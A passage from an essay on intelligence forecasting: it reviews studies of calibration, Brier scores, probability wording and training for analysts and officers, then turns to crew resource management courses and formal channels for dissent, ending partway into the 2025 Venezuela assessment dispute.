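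Mandel also calculated Brier scores of 0.188 for the market, 0.194 for the readers' own first forecasts and 0.252 for the reports. The five readers, working alone, did about as well as the market. Their score improved to 0.150 after they read the reports, so the reports evidently contained useful information that the inferred probabilities did not capture.

None of these scores is good. By the figures in the table, about 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who gave every event a zero probability would have scored about 0.18, slightly better than the market. This comparison is rough, because Mandel counted a question once for each reader. The way the researchers made the questions may partly explain the poor scores. In an example they invented, a warning that a country will be "more at risk" of violence becomes a question about at least 100 deaths within a week. A reader could easily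 infer too high a probability for something so specific. But the reports scored no better on the 28 questions that kept the original loose wording.

Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way. The analysts would answer with the official probability words, so nobody would have to guess what a report meant.

### Predicting who would build the bomb

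Historical estimates have the advantage that their outcomes are known, even for ten-year forecasts. Miller, in the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), scored 199 American judgments from 1957 to 1966 about whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. About a fifth of all the judgments were too vague to include.

The early estimates were bad. In 1957 and 1958, they gave 14 claims a 100 percent chance of being true, and only 6 were true. From 1960 to 1966, 29 of 31 such claims were true. The share of vague judgments fell slightly, so vagueness doesn't explain the improvement. New satellites probably don't explain it either, since they mostly photographed countries other than those on which the estimates improved, and photographs of a reactor don't show what its owner intends to do with it.

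Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. This is plausible, but the 199 judgments are not independent. West Germany and Japan account for 20 each. Once the estimators stopped expecting West Germany to build a bomb, they could repeat the correct answer in every later estimate and get credit each time.

### What rounding to official words costs

An analyst who believes the chance is 72 percent and writes "likely" discards some information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters, using 888,328 forecasts from the tournament that Tetlock and Mellers mention. The 1,832 forecasters were volunteers who answered in percentages, on average 76 days before a question closed. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of its official band and calculated how much worse the Brier scores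 became. They repeated this with three equal bands, because many analysts use low, moderate and high confidence as if they were probabilities. They also repeated it with two, because a phrase like "we assess" only implies that something is more likely than not.

| Average increase in Brier score | Seven official words | Three levels | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
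| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Top 2 percent ("superforecasters") | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The percentages for the best forecasters are huge partly because they come from dividing by very small numbers. A forecaster who gives an event a 2 percent chance scores 0.0004 if it doesn't happen. Rounding the forecast to the middle of the lowest of three bands raises it to about 17 percent and the score to 0.028, which is seventy times worse but still good. The median losses for the top group were 1.7, 55 and 142 percent.

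Using the official seven words therefore made most people's forecasts barely less accurate. An increase of 0.7 percent on the average score of 0.153 is about 0.001, far less than the roughly 0.04 added by misreading a lone probability word in the experiment with NATO's table. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, likewise found that the Canadian forecasts lose substantial accuracy if readers rely on their own interpretations of the words.

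Using confidence levels as substitutes for probabilities reduces accuracy much more, mainly for a service's best forecasters. Friedman and colleagues found that superforecasters could use about eleven probability bands on average. Skill, practice, teamwork and an hour of training in probability were all associated with finer distinctions, while education and numeracy made no clear difference. A unit could therefore let anyone with a good forecasting record report a numerical probability without first testing their mathematics.

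This was a simulation, since nobody in the tournament was assigned to answer in words. Friedman's experiment at the National War College did assign people to words or numbers, and answering in numbers made people less accurate because weak judges gave extreme estimates. The tournament data show a trace of the same problem, since rounding the most extreme estimates into seven equal bands slightly improved the median score for forecasters as a whole.

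### Why were the Canadian analysts so cautious?

The Canadian study can't separate the effect of Barnes's word scale from other influences on the forecasts, so a service that adopts only the scale may not get the same results. Barnes introduced the scale together with other standards, as Mandel explains in an article for the magazine Policy Options (2014). His analysts were also specialists who consulted colleagues, and managers reviewed their forecasts. The study had no comparison unit without the scale and no scores from before Barnes introduced it.

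A scale may also not be enough to make forecasts well calibrated. The badly calibrated nuclear estimates of 1957 and 1958 came from the Board of National Estimates under Sherman Kent, whose own table of probability words existed by then. His colleagues may have ignored it, but a new service's analysts could do that too. Recording numbers doesn't seem to explain the Canadian analysts' accuracy either, because Mandel and Irwin report similar accuracy and underconfidence whether or not the analysts assigned them. The scale clearly did make it possible to score the forecasts.

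Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability made the analysts cautious. An analyst must defend a forecast to a manager and then to skeptical officials, whereas the overconfident national security officials were only answering a survey. Laboratory studies have found that people become less overconfident when they expect to justify their judgments. The Canadian data also fit this explanation. People usually become more overconfident on harder questions, but these analysts became more underconfident on harder and more important ones.

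The scale may be part of the explanation. It had no step between 9 and 10 out of ten, so an analyst who was 97 percent sure, and unwilling to claim certainty, had to write 90. But this can't explain why events given a 60 or 75 percent chance happened more often than forecast too. The managers may also have toned down their analysts' forecasts, in which case the analysts' own judgments may have been better calibrated than the published ones.

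Accountability doesn't always make people underconfident, either. The American reports that Stastny and Lehner studied were consensus reports on sensitive topics, and the probabilities they implied were mostly too high. Tetlock and Mellers point out that failing to predict a disaster usually brings more blame than predicting one that never comes. If a lieutenant's commander remembers only the attacks she failed to predict, she has a reason to report a 70 percent chance of attack when she believes it is 40 percent.

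## Trials of training officers and analysts to judge their own certainty

A lieutenant reporting by radio has to judge her own certainty because, unlike an analyst in a strategic intelligence unit, she has no manager who can correct her probabilities before the report goes out. Researchers have tried to teach this skill to senior officials, analysts, students and volunteers, but hardly ever to junior officers. The only junior officers recorded in the trials below were about two people in a group of 70 analysts (3 percent).

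### How often senior officials are right

Between 2015 and 2023, Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. About three-quarters were serving military officers, many near the rank of colonel, and the rest were civilians. All were students at military colleges in Canada, Norway and the United States or at NATO's college. In most classes more than 90 percent of the students took part, so the results don't just reflect students who like this kind of test.

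Each official judged 30 to 40 statements, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most statements were about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Friedman compared the officials with volunteers in the big forecasting tournament and with 775 members of the public who took one of the War College surveys online.

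| Stated probability | Officials: share true | Tournament volunteers | Online public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% | – | – |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

(The article's introduction gives 58 percent for the 90 percent row.) The officials were about as overconfident as the public and much more overconfident than the volunteers, but the volunteers could choose their questions and revise their answers for weeks. When officials expressed complete certainty by answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

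Some officials answered with official probability words instead of percentages, and they were overconfident too. The statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time, while Directive 203 now defines the phrase as 95 to 99 percent.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. On the whole they gave higher probabilities to the true statements, but overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped.

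The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were shown. Statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time, a gap of 22 points. For statements they gave a 90 percent chance, the gap was 33 points. Odd wording could have caused this, so Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and randomly gave each official one version of each question. Half might judge the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State since 2010, while the other half judged the chance that the Islamic State had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100 percent. They added up to 110 on average, and to more than 100 for 244 of the 280 questions.

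This comes to about 5 points too many per statement, which is small compared with the overconfidence. Still, a lieutenant who asks herself "Will they cross tonight?" will probably estimate a slightly higher chance of a crossing than one who asks "Will they stay where they are?" Friedman recommends weighing several possibilities at once. In 2002, American analysts focused on whether Iraq had bought aluminum tubes to enrich uranium. There was also evidence that the tubes were for ordinary rockets, and they were. Naming the two-vehicle patrol in the report from the bridge applies the same advice on a small scale.

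### A two-minute briefing

Friedman also tested whether a warning would help. He had 689 randomly chosen officials read a short briefing before the survey, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The briefing showed how overconfident earlier classes had been and explained that almost everyone in them would have scored better by expressing less certainty. Officials spent an average of two minutes on it.

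Those who read it had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a lot for two minutes of reading. Their answers were also closer to 50 percent, at an average of 23 points away instead of 28. Friedman estimates that this extra caution accounts for 91 percent of the improvement.

But the briefed officials still did worse than the 0.250 for always answering 50 percent.

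Lowering all of one's probabilities is also different from knowing which of them are weak. Suppose a clerk had taken the unbriefed officials' answers and multiplied the distance of each one from 50 percent by the same number, k. The new score would be

0.25 + k²A − 2kB

where A is the average squared distance of the answers from 50 percent and B measures how far they lean toward the truth. With k = 1 the score is the actual 0.291, so A − 2B is 0.041. The average distance was 0.28, so A must be at least 0.28 squared, or 0.078. The briefing cut the average distance to 0.23, which corresponds to a k of about 0.82. With these values the clerk's score comes to 0.272 at most.

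Someone who knew nothing about world affairs could therefore have matched the briefing's effect on the average scores by adjusting each official's answers without changing their order from least to most likely. So the average scores are no evidence that the briefing improved the officials' discrimination.

Caution has some value of its own. A battalion commander who would move his reserve at 70 percent certainty shouldn't move it on a "90 percent" judgment if such judgments are right only 57 percent of the time. But each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the caution lasted until the next day. Friedman suggests that if such a warning works only briefly, organizations could build it into routine procedures. They might print it on the report form, for example.

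### How feedback training works

The briefing told officials about other people's errors. In feedback training, each person finds out about her own.

The trainee answers a long list of questions and writes down the chance that each answer is right. An instructor then groups the answers by stated chance and counts how many in each group are right. Suppose a lieutenant marks 40 answers as 90 percent sure and 26 of them are right. She was right only 65 percent of the time when she felt 90 percent sure. She then answers a new list, using "90 percent" only for answers she feels surer of, and the instructor counts again.

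The list of questions has to be long because chance can skew the results for a small group of answers. If 40 answers each really had a 90 percent chance of being right, the share of right answers would typically be within about 5 points of 90, so a result of 65 would be clear evidence of overconfidence. With five answers, the typical error is about 13 points. A lieutenant who sends a few forecasts a week would need months to collect 40 that she had rated at 90 percent, so trainers use general knowledge quizzes.

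Showing people how their results compare with what they expected matters more than telling them the right answers and their total score. Kelly and Mandel distinguish between these two kinds of feedback in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. Studies of feedback that gives only answers and a score have had mixed results. Some people overcorrect, and others decide they knew the answer all along. Kelly and Mandel also mention that weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are very well calibrated, and all of them learn quickly whether they were right. They also make the same kind of judgment repeatedly, unlike officers who change posts every two or three years.

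In an early experiment reported in *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each session. The trainees improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. About a third of the participants had used probabilities well on some tasks before any training. The U.S. Army probably paid for this work. A 1978 version has the report number TR-78-A32, and according to the U.S. Army Research Institute's *Abstracts of ARI Research Publications, FY 1978* (1980), the institute's "A series" consisted of reports by its contractors.

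Lichtenstein later concluded with Kadane, in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982), that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. They point out that without feedback along the way, a sensible person should expect to be well calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that an enemy offensive will start tonight, and expects it to cross all ten bridges in her sector if it does. She should then give each crossing a 70 percent chance. By morning either all ten crossings or none will have happened, and she will look badly calibrated either way, however good her judgment was.

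This is a good reason not to grade a lieutenant on one night's reports, but it is a weaker objection to the evidence of overconfidence, which Kadane and Lichtenstein themselves suspected was sound. Friedman used more than 250 questions on many subjects over eight years, and all nineteen of his classes were overconfident.

### A course for intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course, Calibrated Probability Assessments, on 70 analysts from Canadian government departments. An intelligence organization that had already used the course wanted to know whether it worked. The analysts were mostly civilians and had about five years' experience on average.

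The course has six video modules and takes three or four hours. Analysts take six quizzes with feedback and learn two techniques for checking a probability. One is an imaginary bet. Suppose the lieutenant says there is a 60 percent chance that the enemy will cross. She then chooses between a bet that pays $1,000 if the enemy crosses and a wheel that has a 60 percent chance of paying $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, her estimate is too high, and she lowers it until she has no preference. The other technique is the premortem, in which she assumes her forecast was wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts the forecast.

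Before and after the course, the analysts answered 40 questions about the populations of cities. Half were true-or-false statements, and the analysts gave their confidence in each answer, from 50 to 100 percent. For the other half, such as the population of Toronto, they gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true figure. Kelly and Mandel measured bias as average confidence minus the share of right answers, so a positive score means overconfidence and a negative score means underconfidence.

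Averaged over both kinds of question, bias fell from 21 points to 1, but the final figure was small because two opposite errors nearly canceled out. The analysts had started out overconfident about their ranges and underconfident about the true-or-false statements. The course made them less confident about both, so their ranges improved but their true-or-false answers became more underconfident. The published averages imply that after the course they were still at least 12 points underconfident on the statements and 14 points overconfident on the ranges.

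If the analysts had learned to judge how much they knew, their confidence should have gone down where it was too high and up where it was too low. People who improved a lot on one kind of question should also have tended to improve on the other, but they didn't. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course simply lowered confidence. They also find the teaching material lopsided, because its tables show two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence, and a premortem has analysts look only for reasons to be less sure.

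The study had no comparison group, so taking the test twice could account for some of the change, although the researchers used different questions each time and matched them for difficulty or familiarity. More balanced teaching might work better, but giving this course to a unit like the Canadian forecasters, who were already too timid, would probably make its forecasts worse.

### An hour of training in how to forecast

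Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, got better results by teaching people how to arrive at a probability instead of only how to check one. They were part of the Good Judgment Project, a team in the tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They randomly assigned volunteers to an online lesson of less than an hour or to no lesson. The volunteers then spent about nine months forecasting answers to questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

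In the lesson, people learned to look up how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, revise a forecast when new evidence arrived, and watch for common biases. Chang and colleagues use Iraq to illustrate looking up how often something happens. In 2003, eight of the world's 194 countries had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them, and about 13 percent had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons of some kind. In the Middle East, the figure was three countries out of 18, or about 17 percent. American agencies wrote about Iraq's weapons in terms that President Bush took to mean certainty. The example is a little unfair, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and was not a typical country. But an analyst who started at 17 percent would at least have had to explain why he became nearly certain.

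The trained volunteers beat the others in all four years, by 6 to 12 percent. In the first year, their average Brier score was 0.38, compared with 0.42 for the others. (The tournament used an older version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Friedman's.) The training reduced overconfidence. It also improved discrimination, which neither Friedman's briefing nor the Canadian course seems to have done.

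Trained volunteers updated their forecasts more often, and this extra work accounted for part of their gain in the first year. Experience alone did little, as volunteers who returned for another year without training were no better than untrained newcomers, even though they could see their scores and rankings.

In the final year, trained volunteers could tick a box to say which principle lay behind a forecast. Forecasts marked as based on similar past events averaged a better score (0.17) than those with no box ticked (0.37). This may exaggerate the method's value, because the volunteers chose when to use it, and questions with clear precedents may be easier.

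These were motivated people. Two-thirds said they had done some graduate study, and Chang and colleagues left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer. They also had plenty of information available at home. A lieutenant can't look up past crossings at dusk, but her battalion's intelligence staff could tell her beforehand how often vehicles on that road have led to a crossing.

### Does it last, and does it carry over?

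Most of Kelly and Mandel's analysts took their second test within a day or two of the course, so the results don't show how long the effects last. The tournament volunteers kept their advantage until the end of each nine-month season. The longest follow-up of feedback training is in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), which was funded by the Navy and the Pentagon. They retested 15 of their former trainees three to twelve months later with 500 questions, alongside 12 untrained people and eight experts (researchers in the field, including themselves).

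| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average overconfidence | +6 points | −3 points | −7 points |
| Share of answers marked 100% sure | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Right when 100% sure | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trainees had kept their caution for months. The bottom row, which measures how well they could tell easy questions from hard ones, is less encouraging. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had divided the questions into an easy half, where people got 81 percent right, and a hard half, where they got 58 percent. Someone who could tell the two halves apart would be about 23 points more confident on the easy half, which is a sensitivity of 1. The trainees were only around 7 points more confident, and statistically they were no better than people with no training.

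The experts were twice as sensitive as the trainees, so it is possible to do better, though the two researchers admitted they didn't know how they had done it. The experts had also tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they became underconfident. The trainees' good calibration may have been partly luck, because the test happened to be about as hard as the quizzes they had trained on.

Skill at judging one's own certainty carries over only partly to new tasks. After training, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students forecast American football games over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour with the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy.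 This is encouraging because the students were forecasting real events, but the researchers call the study exploratory, and they compared matched students.

A service that wants lieutenants to judge enemy movements should therefore train them on enemy movements. Quizzes about cities are a convenient start, but they may teach lieutenants little more than to report lower confidence.

### Overconfident in surveys, underconfident in reports

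Friedman's officials were badly overconfident, while the Canadian analysts were underconfident in their published forecasts. Military culture can't explain the contrast, because Friedman's civilians were as overconfident as his officers. The difference between facts and forecasts can't explain it either, because his officials were even more overconfident about the future. They were also overconfident in both words and numbers, so the way they expressed certainty doesn't explain it.

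Easy questions explain much of the Canadian analysts' underconfidence. The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of their forecasts. Someone with that record can be overconfident by at most 6 points on average, even if he claims certainty every time, but he can be underconfident by as much as 44. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff saw the same effect within individuals. Ten of their 12 untrained participants were underconfident on the easy questions, though nearly all were overconfident overall.

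The analysts also had more control over their questions and wrote about a region they knew, while Friedman's officials had to answer whatever he asked, on topics from oil exports to refugees.

But difficulty can't fully explain the difference, because the Canadians were more underconfident on their harder forecasts, which fits better with accountability. The survey also captured first impressions, whereas several people have reconsidered the judgments in a reviewed report.

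Easy questions probably don't fully explain Kelly and Mandel's results. Before the course, their analysts got 80 percent of the true-or-false statements right, close to the level at which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained people would have been neither over- nor underconfident, yet the analysts were underconfident. Kelly and Mandel had expected overconfidence, because nobody would hold the analysts to account for answers about city populations. They point out that true-or-false statements resemble the forecasts analysts make at work. Perhaps years of defending forecasts have made analysts cautious even when no manager is watching. The same analysts were overconfident about ranges, which they rarely have to give.

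Review could also have the opposite effect, since Friedman notes that discussion can push a group of like-minded people to more extreme views.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give similar people the same questions under different conditions. A field exercise would suit this well because the umpires know the enemy's position and plans. Half of the lieutenants could send their forecasts straight to battalion, and the other half could defend theirs to a company commander first. The Army has run more demanding trials. In one from the 1970s, according to the U.S. Army Research Institute, rifle squads trained for three days by one of two methods and then fought each other in exercises.

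The lieutenant at the bridge should probably expect to be overconfident. Her report is quick and nobody edits it, so it is more like an answer in Friedman's survey than a Canadian forecast. Friedman advises treating things that seem likely as closer to 60 percent than to 90. She had reached her 60 percent chance of a crossing by multiplying a 75 percent chance that the vehicles belonged to a company by an 80 percent chance that a company would cross. If she cuts both figures to 60, the result is 36 percent, and "likely" becomes "unlikely". If she trims only the final figure by a few points, it stays above 50 percent. She can't choose between these corrections from the rule alone, because the choice depends on which of the two steps is weak.

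## Courses and formal channels for disagreeing with superiors

A lieutenant who judges her own certainty well may still report to a commander who has made up his mind. If he interprets "low confidence" as timidity, or cuts the phrase before passing her report to brigade, she has to object or let it go. Some services run courses that teach juniors to object. Foreign ministries and intelligence agencies have also set up formal dissent channels that let a subordinate put a disagreement on record or send it past the immediate superior.

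### Teaching juniors to question the captain

The courses come from civil aviation. In 1981 United Airlines started what became crew resource management, which trains a flight crew to share information and work as a team. A copilot, for example, learns to tell the captain when the captain seems to be making a mistake. The U.S. Navy's version for its aviators lists assertiveness as one of seven skills. Bridge resource management is the equivalent for ships. Its designers first meant it to improve relations between a ship's master and the pilot who comes aboard to guide the ship through crowded or dangerous water.

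In 2006 the U.S. Navy added such a course to the training of surface warfare officers, who run its ships. The course took 34 hours, including 20 hours in a simulator and a one-hour lesson on open communication.

*An evaluation of the effectiveness of bridge resource management training* (O'Connor, 2011) compared 142 officers who had taken the course with 24 who had not. All 166 were junior officers, closer in rank to the lieutenant than almost anyone in the forecasting studies. They answered ten multiple-choice questions about human causes of accidents, such as fatigue and poor communication, and rated how much they agreed with statements about stress, teamwork and command.

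The trained officers got 55 percent of the questions right and the untrained officers 50 percent. Neither this difference nor the difference in their attitudes was significant. O'Connor also gave the quiz to 183 junior naval aviators, all of whom had taken the aircrew training, and they got 69 percent right. For the attitude comparison, he used 199 junior aviators. The table shows the differences between the groups' attitudes in standard deviations.

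| Statements about | Trained and untrained ship's officers | Aviators and trained ship's officers |
|---|---|---|
| One's own stress | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Other people's stress | 0.04 | 1.41 |
| Communication | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Responsibility of command | 0.14 | 1.42 |

By the usual standard, a difference of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large. The aviators' attitudes were closer to what the courses teach on everything except their own stress.

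This is weaker evidence against the ship's course than it looks. With only 24 untrained officers, the true gap on the quiz could plausibly be anything from zero to about 10 points. The 5-point gap would just have reached the usual threshold for significance on its own, but O'Connor used a stricter test because he compared three groups. He also did not assign officers to the course at random, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

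The course also did not explicitly cover most of the topics in the quiz. O'Connor counts this against the course, because research on accidents suggests those topics matter. That criticism is fair, but the mismatch also means the quiz can't show whether the officers learned what their instructors did teach.

He blames the lack of effect mainly on the Navy adapting a civilian course, based on research about airline crews, without first studying what its own bridge teams needed. The aviators' course came from research on military aircrews.

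The gap between aviators and ship's officers may have as much to do with rank as with training. Naval aviators say that there is no rank in the cockpit. O'Connor remarks that this isn't always true in the air and is never true on a ship, where the crew is much larger and more hierarchical. He had no untrained aviators for comparison, so he couldn't separate the effect of rank from that of training.

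His questionnaire included a statement that the officer of the deck, who is in charge of the bridge during a watch, should say his plans aloud and make sure the others have understood them. While he was analyzing the answers, ship's officers told him that this made no sense in their community, and he left the statement out of his results. We can learn more about speaking up from their reaction than from the averages, because a junior officer can hardly question a plan that nobody has told her.

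### From the classroom to the simulator

The German Navy ran a better-controlled trial at its naval academy, with 117 junior officers in six consecutive classes. Three classes, 57 officers in all, took a five-day classroom course in bridge resource management, and the others followed the normal schedule. The academy chose the classes according to its timetable rather than at random, but the two groups started with similar knowledge and attitudes.

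The course raised the officers' average score on a knowledge test from 14 to 17 points out of 50, while the comparison group stayed at 14. Attitudes did not change. Each officer then commanded a boat in an exercise at sea, and observers who didn't know who had taken the course rated each one's leadership, cooperation, decisions and awareness of the situation. The groups did about equally well on all four and on completing the task.

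The exercise was fairly easy, so there was little room to do better. But the behavior ratings showed no sign of an effect that a harder task might have revealed. The most likely reason is that the instructors taught general principles and left the officers to work out how to use them in a boat. People seldom apply a principle they learned in a classroom to a new task unless they practice using it on that task.

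The German Navy therefore made its next attempt in a navigation simulator. *Effectiveness of a simulator-based bridge resource management training module*, a conference report, describes a four-hour unit. It began with a two-hour lecture that stressed the exchange of relevant information. The bridge team then practiced in the simulator for an hour, and instructors gave detailed feedback on the skills from the lecture. Ten teams (54 sailors) took the unit, and 14 teams (72 sailors) had the standard simulator training.

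In a later simulator run, sailors in both groups reported sightings and instrument readings about every 100 seconds. But in the teams that had taken the unit, someone said what the situation meant or what the commander intended every 5.5 minutes, compared with every 9 minutes in the other teams.

The run also put every team on course for a collision. The published test result implies that four of the 14 comparison teams collided and none of the other ten did. If four of the 24 teams were going to collide regardless of the unit, all four would have been in the comparison group by chance about 9 percent of the time.

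In the conference report, the differences in communication and collisions both narrowly missed statistical significance. Röttger and Krey (2021), in *Experimental study on the effects of a single simulator-based bridge resource management*, appear to describe the same trial, with the same numbers of teams and sailors. They report that the teams with the unit shared information significantly more often, had significantly fewer collisions and had better attitudes toward open communication. Results this close to the threshold can be significant or not depending on the test, so whether they are called significant matters less than the small size of the trial. Röttger and Krey call the effects rather small and attribute this to the single round of practice and feedback.

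The result is still encouraging, because the change was in the sharing of judgments and intentions, which officers need to hear before they can disagree with them. Sailors found the new unit less interesting and relevant than other sailors found the standard training. In the classroom trial, officers had rated the new course as more interesting and relevant than the normal lessons, but it had no measurable effect on what they did at sea. A service that judges its courses by students' ratings could therefore easily keep the less effective one.

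Neither German trial counted how often a junior contradicted a superior. The simulator results are for whole teams, so the extra talk may have come mostly from the commander.

### Thirty years of training aircrew

Aircrew training has a much longer record. O'Connor summarizes eight evaluations from the 1990s, which found that U.S. naval aviators liked their course, learned from it and behaved better as crews afterward. O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012) evaluated the course again in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the U.S Navy's crew resource management*, using 51,570 answers to one item in a safety survey, 172 knowledge tests, 553 attitude questionnaires, and the rate of mishaps involving poor crew coordination from 1997 to 2007.

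Aviators thought the training was useful, and they generally knew the material and had the attitudes it was meant to teach. But there was no evidence that it affected the mishap rate.

The training may still prevent accidents. Every naval aviator takes it each year, so there is no untrained group for comparison, and the Navy began it years before 1997, so the data don't cover any period before the training. O'Connor had hoped to compare aviation and ship accidents, but investigators had recorded the cause of 65 percent of major ship mishaps as unknown.

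After a merchant shipping company introduced bridge training, its accidents fell over four years from one per 30 ship-years to one per 90, according to a 1998 conference paper that O'Connor cites. There was no comparison fleet, and the company may also have improved its ships or procedures in that time.

O'Connor and colleagues want the aviators' course to concentrate on behavior, especially under stress, and want observers to check whether crews use the skills in the aircraft. This fits the German results. In such a course, the lieutenant would practice saying "I disagree, sir, only one man has seen them" to an instructor playing an impatient major. None of these studies measured whether officers stated how sure they were, and pointing out a ship that is visibly too close is easier than defending a doubt about something nobody can see.

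### Taking a disagreement past the boss

A course helps only if the junior speaks up at the time and the superior listens. Dissent channels are for cases where he doesn't.

The best-known formal channel for dissent is the State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971 during the Vietnam War. A diplomat who disagrees with a policy can write to the Policy Planning Staff, which must see that the diplomat gets an answer. The department's rules forbid reprisals, but nobody has to change the policy. The channel is meant for disputes about what the government should do, while an analyst or a lieutenant is more likely to disagree about what is true and how sure anyone can be.

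American intelligence analysts can take that kind of dispute to an official called the analytic ombuds. Directive 203, which sets the rules for how analysts write about uncertainty, also sets out how the ombuds works. It requires every agency to name a person or office to answer analysts' concerns about breaches of its standards. An analyst outside ODNI must exhaust her own agency's procedures before taking a complaint to ODNI's ombuds, unless she believes those procedures won't keep it confidential.

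The ombuds can advise her, arbitrate, make recommendations and open an inquiry into bias or political pressure. The directive gives him no power to change a report or block its release, and it sets no deadline for an answer.

An analyst's main protection when she complains is confidentiality, but it does not cover significant misconduct or violations of law or ethics. It may therefore not protect her if she says that a superior falsified a report. In a small office, her superior may also guess from the subject of the complaint that she made it.

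The ombuds is a senior executive who holds no other job in ODNI and operates independently, but he reports to the deputy director for mission integration, who is also in charge of applying the standards to the agencies' reports. In *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026), a former CIA analyst who served on the National Security Council staff under Presidents Biden and Trump calls the arrangement "a complaint box held by the perpetrator". She wants Congress to give the ombuds an inspector general's protections, a direct line to the oversight committees, and written notice before anyone removes him.

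This would make a complaint harder to suppress, but it could also discourage some analysts from complaining. The ombuds now works informally, and an analyst who only wants her editor to restore the word "unlikely" may not want members of Congress to hear about it.

Outsiders can't tell how well the system works. The directive requires the ombuds to set rules for tracking complaints and to find ways to measure performance, but not to publish the results. There is therefore no public count of how many analysts have complained, how many reports changed as a result, or how many people suffered for complaining.

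Formal channels can also be too slow. Curlee recalls that in Baghdad in March 2005, when she was a junior analyst, a general who was due to speak to the president in an hour sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph of rising attacks and told her to print the result, which she did. This is one person's memory, published 21 years later. Even a powerful ombuds could not have heard a complaint within that hour, and a lieutenant whose commander changes her report at dusk has even less time to make one.

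### Recorded dissents and appointed critics

An analyst can also try to get her disagreement into the report itself. National intelligence estimates, which give the joint view of the American agencies, have traditionally noted minority views. In Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, a former CIA manager lists footnotes and alternate text among the established means of dissent. ODNI's directive also requires that readers be told of significant differences, such as those between two agencies.

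A footnote is quick to read and needs no investigation. It can help a reader even if the minority is wrong, because it shows that informed people disagree. The students in the War College experiment were more willing to wait for more information when they read that analysts disagreed, though not always for good reasons.

But a dissenting footnote normally states an agency's view. A junior analyst first has to persuade her own superiors, and if she fails, the reader may never learn that anyone disagreed. If she succeeds, the agency's name gives her some cover, since nobody outside it needs to know who wrote the footnote.

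Recording a dissent doesn't ensure that it reaches everyone who hears the main conclusion. According to Curlee, the disputed judgment about Iraq's aluminum tubes reached the public before the invasion, while the dissents stayed classified. A footnote is easy to leave out of a summary or a speech, as is a confidence level in a report's second sentence. Putting the disagreement in the same sentence as the judgment would make it harder to omit.

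Other services assign officers to argue against the prevailing assessment. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate office after it failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973, and Dutch defense intelligence has one too. Disagreeing is these officers' job, so they don't have to risk their careers to do it. But colleagues can easily discount what they write, knowing they would have objected anyway. An officer outside such a unit who disagrees with her own commander is taking a risk, which makes her doubt more informative.

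Fifty years after the 1973 war, Israel was surprised again, this time by Hamas. Just Security describes early warnings that officials overlooked or dismissed, and biases that nobody challenged. The failure shows that having an official critic doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a warning. It doesn't show that the office was useless, since the office may have prevented other failures that we never heard of.

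### The Venezuela assessment

In May 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which combines intelligence from U.S. agencies into joint assessments. Their removal is a hard test of how far American rules protect people who deliver unwelcome judgments.

The Trump administration wanted to use the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to deport Venezuelans it accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. Its argument depended on a link between the gang and Venezuela's government. In January, Curlee, then on the National Security Council staff, passed the question to the National Intelligence Council. According to Just Security, the intelligence council answered in February that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang's activities in the United States.

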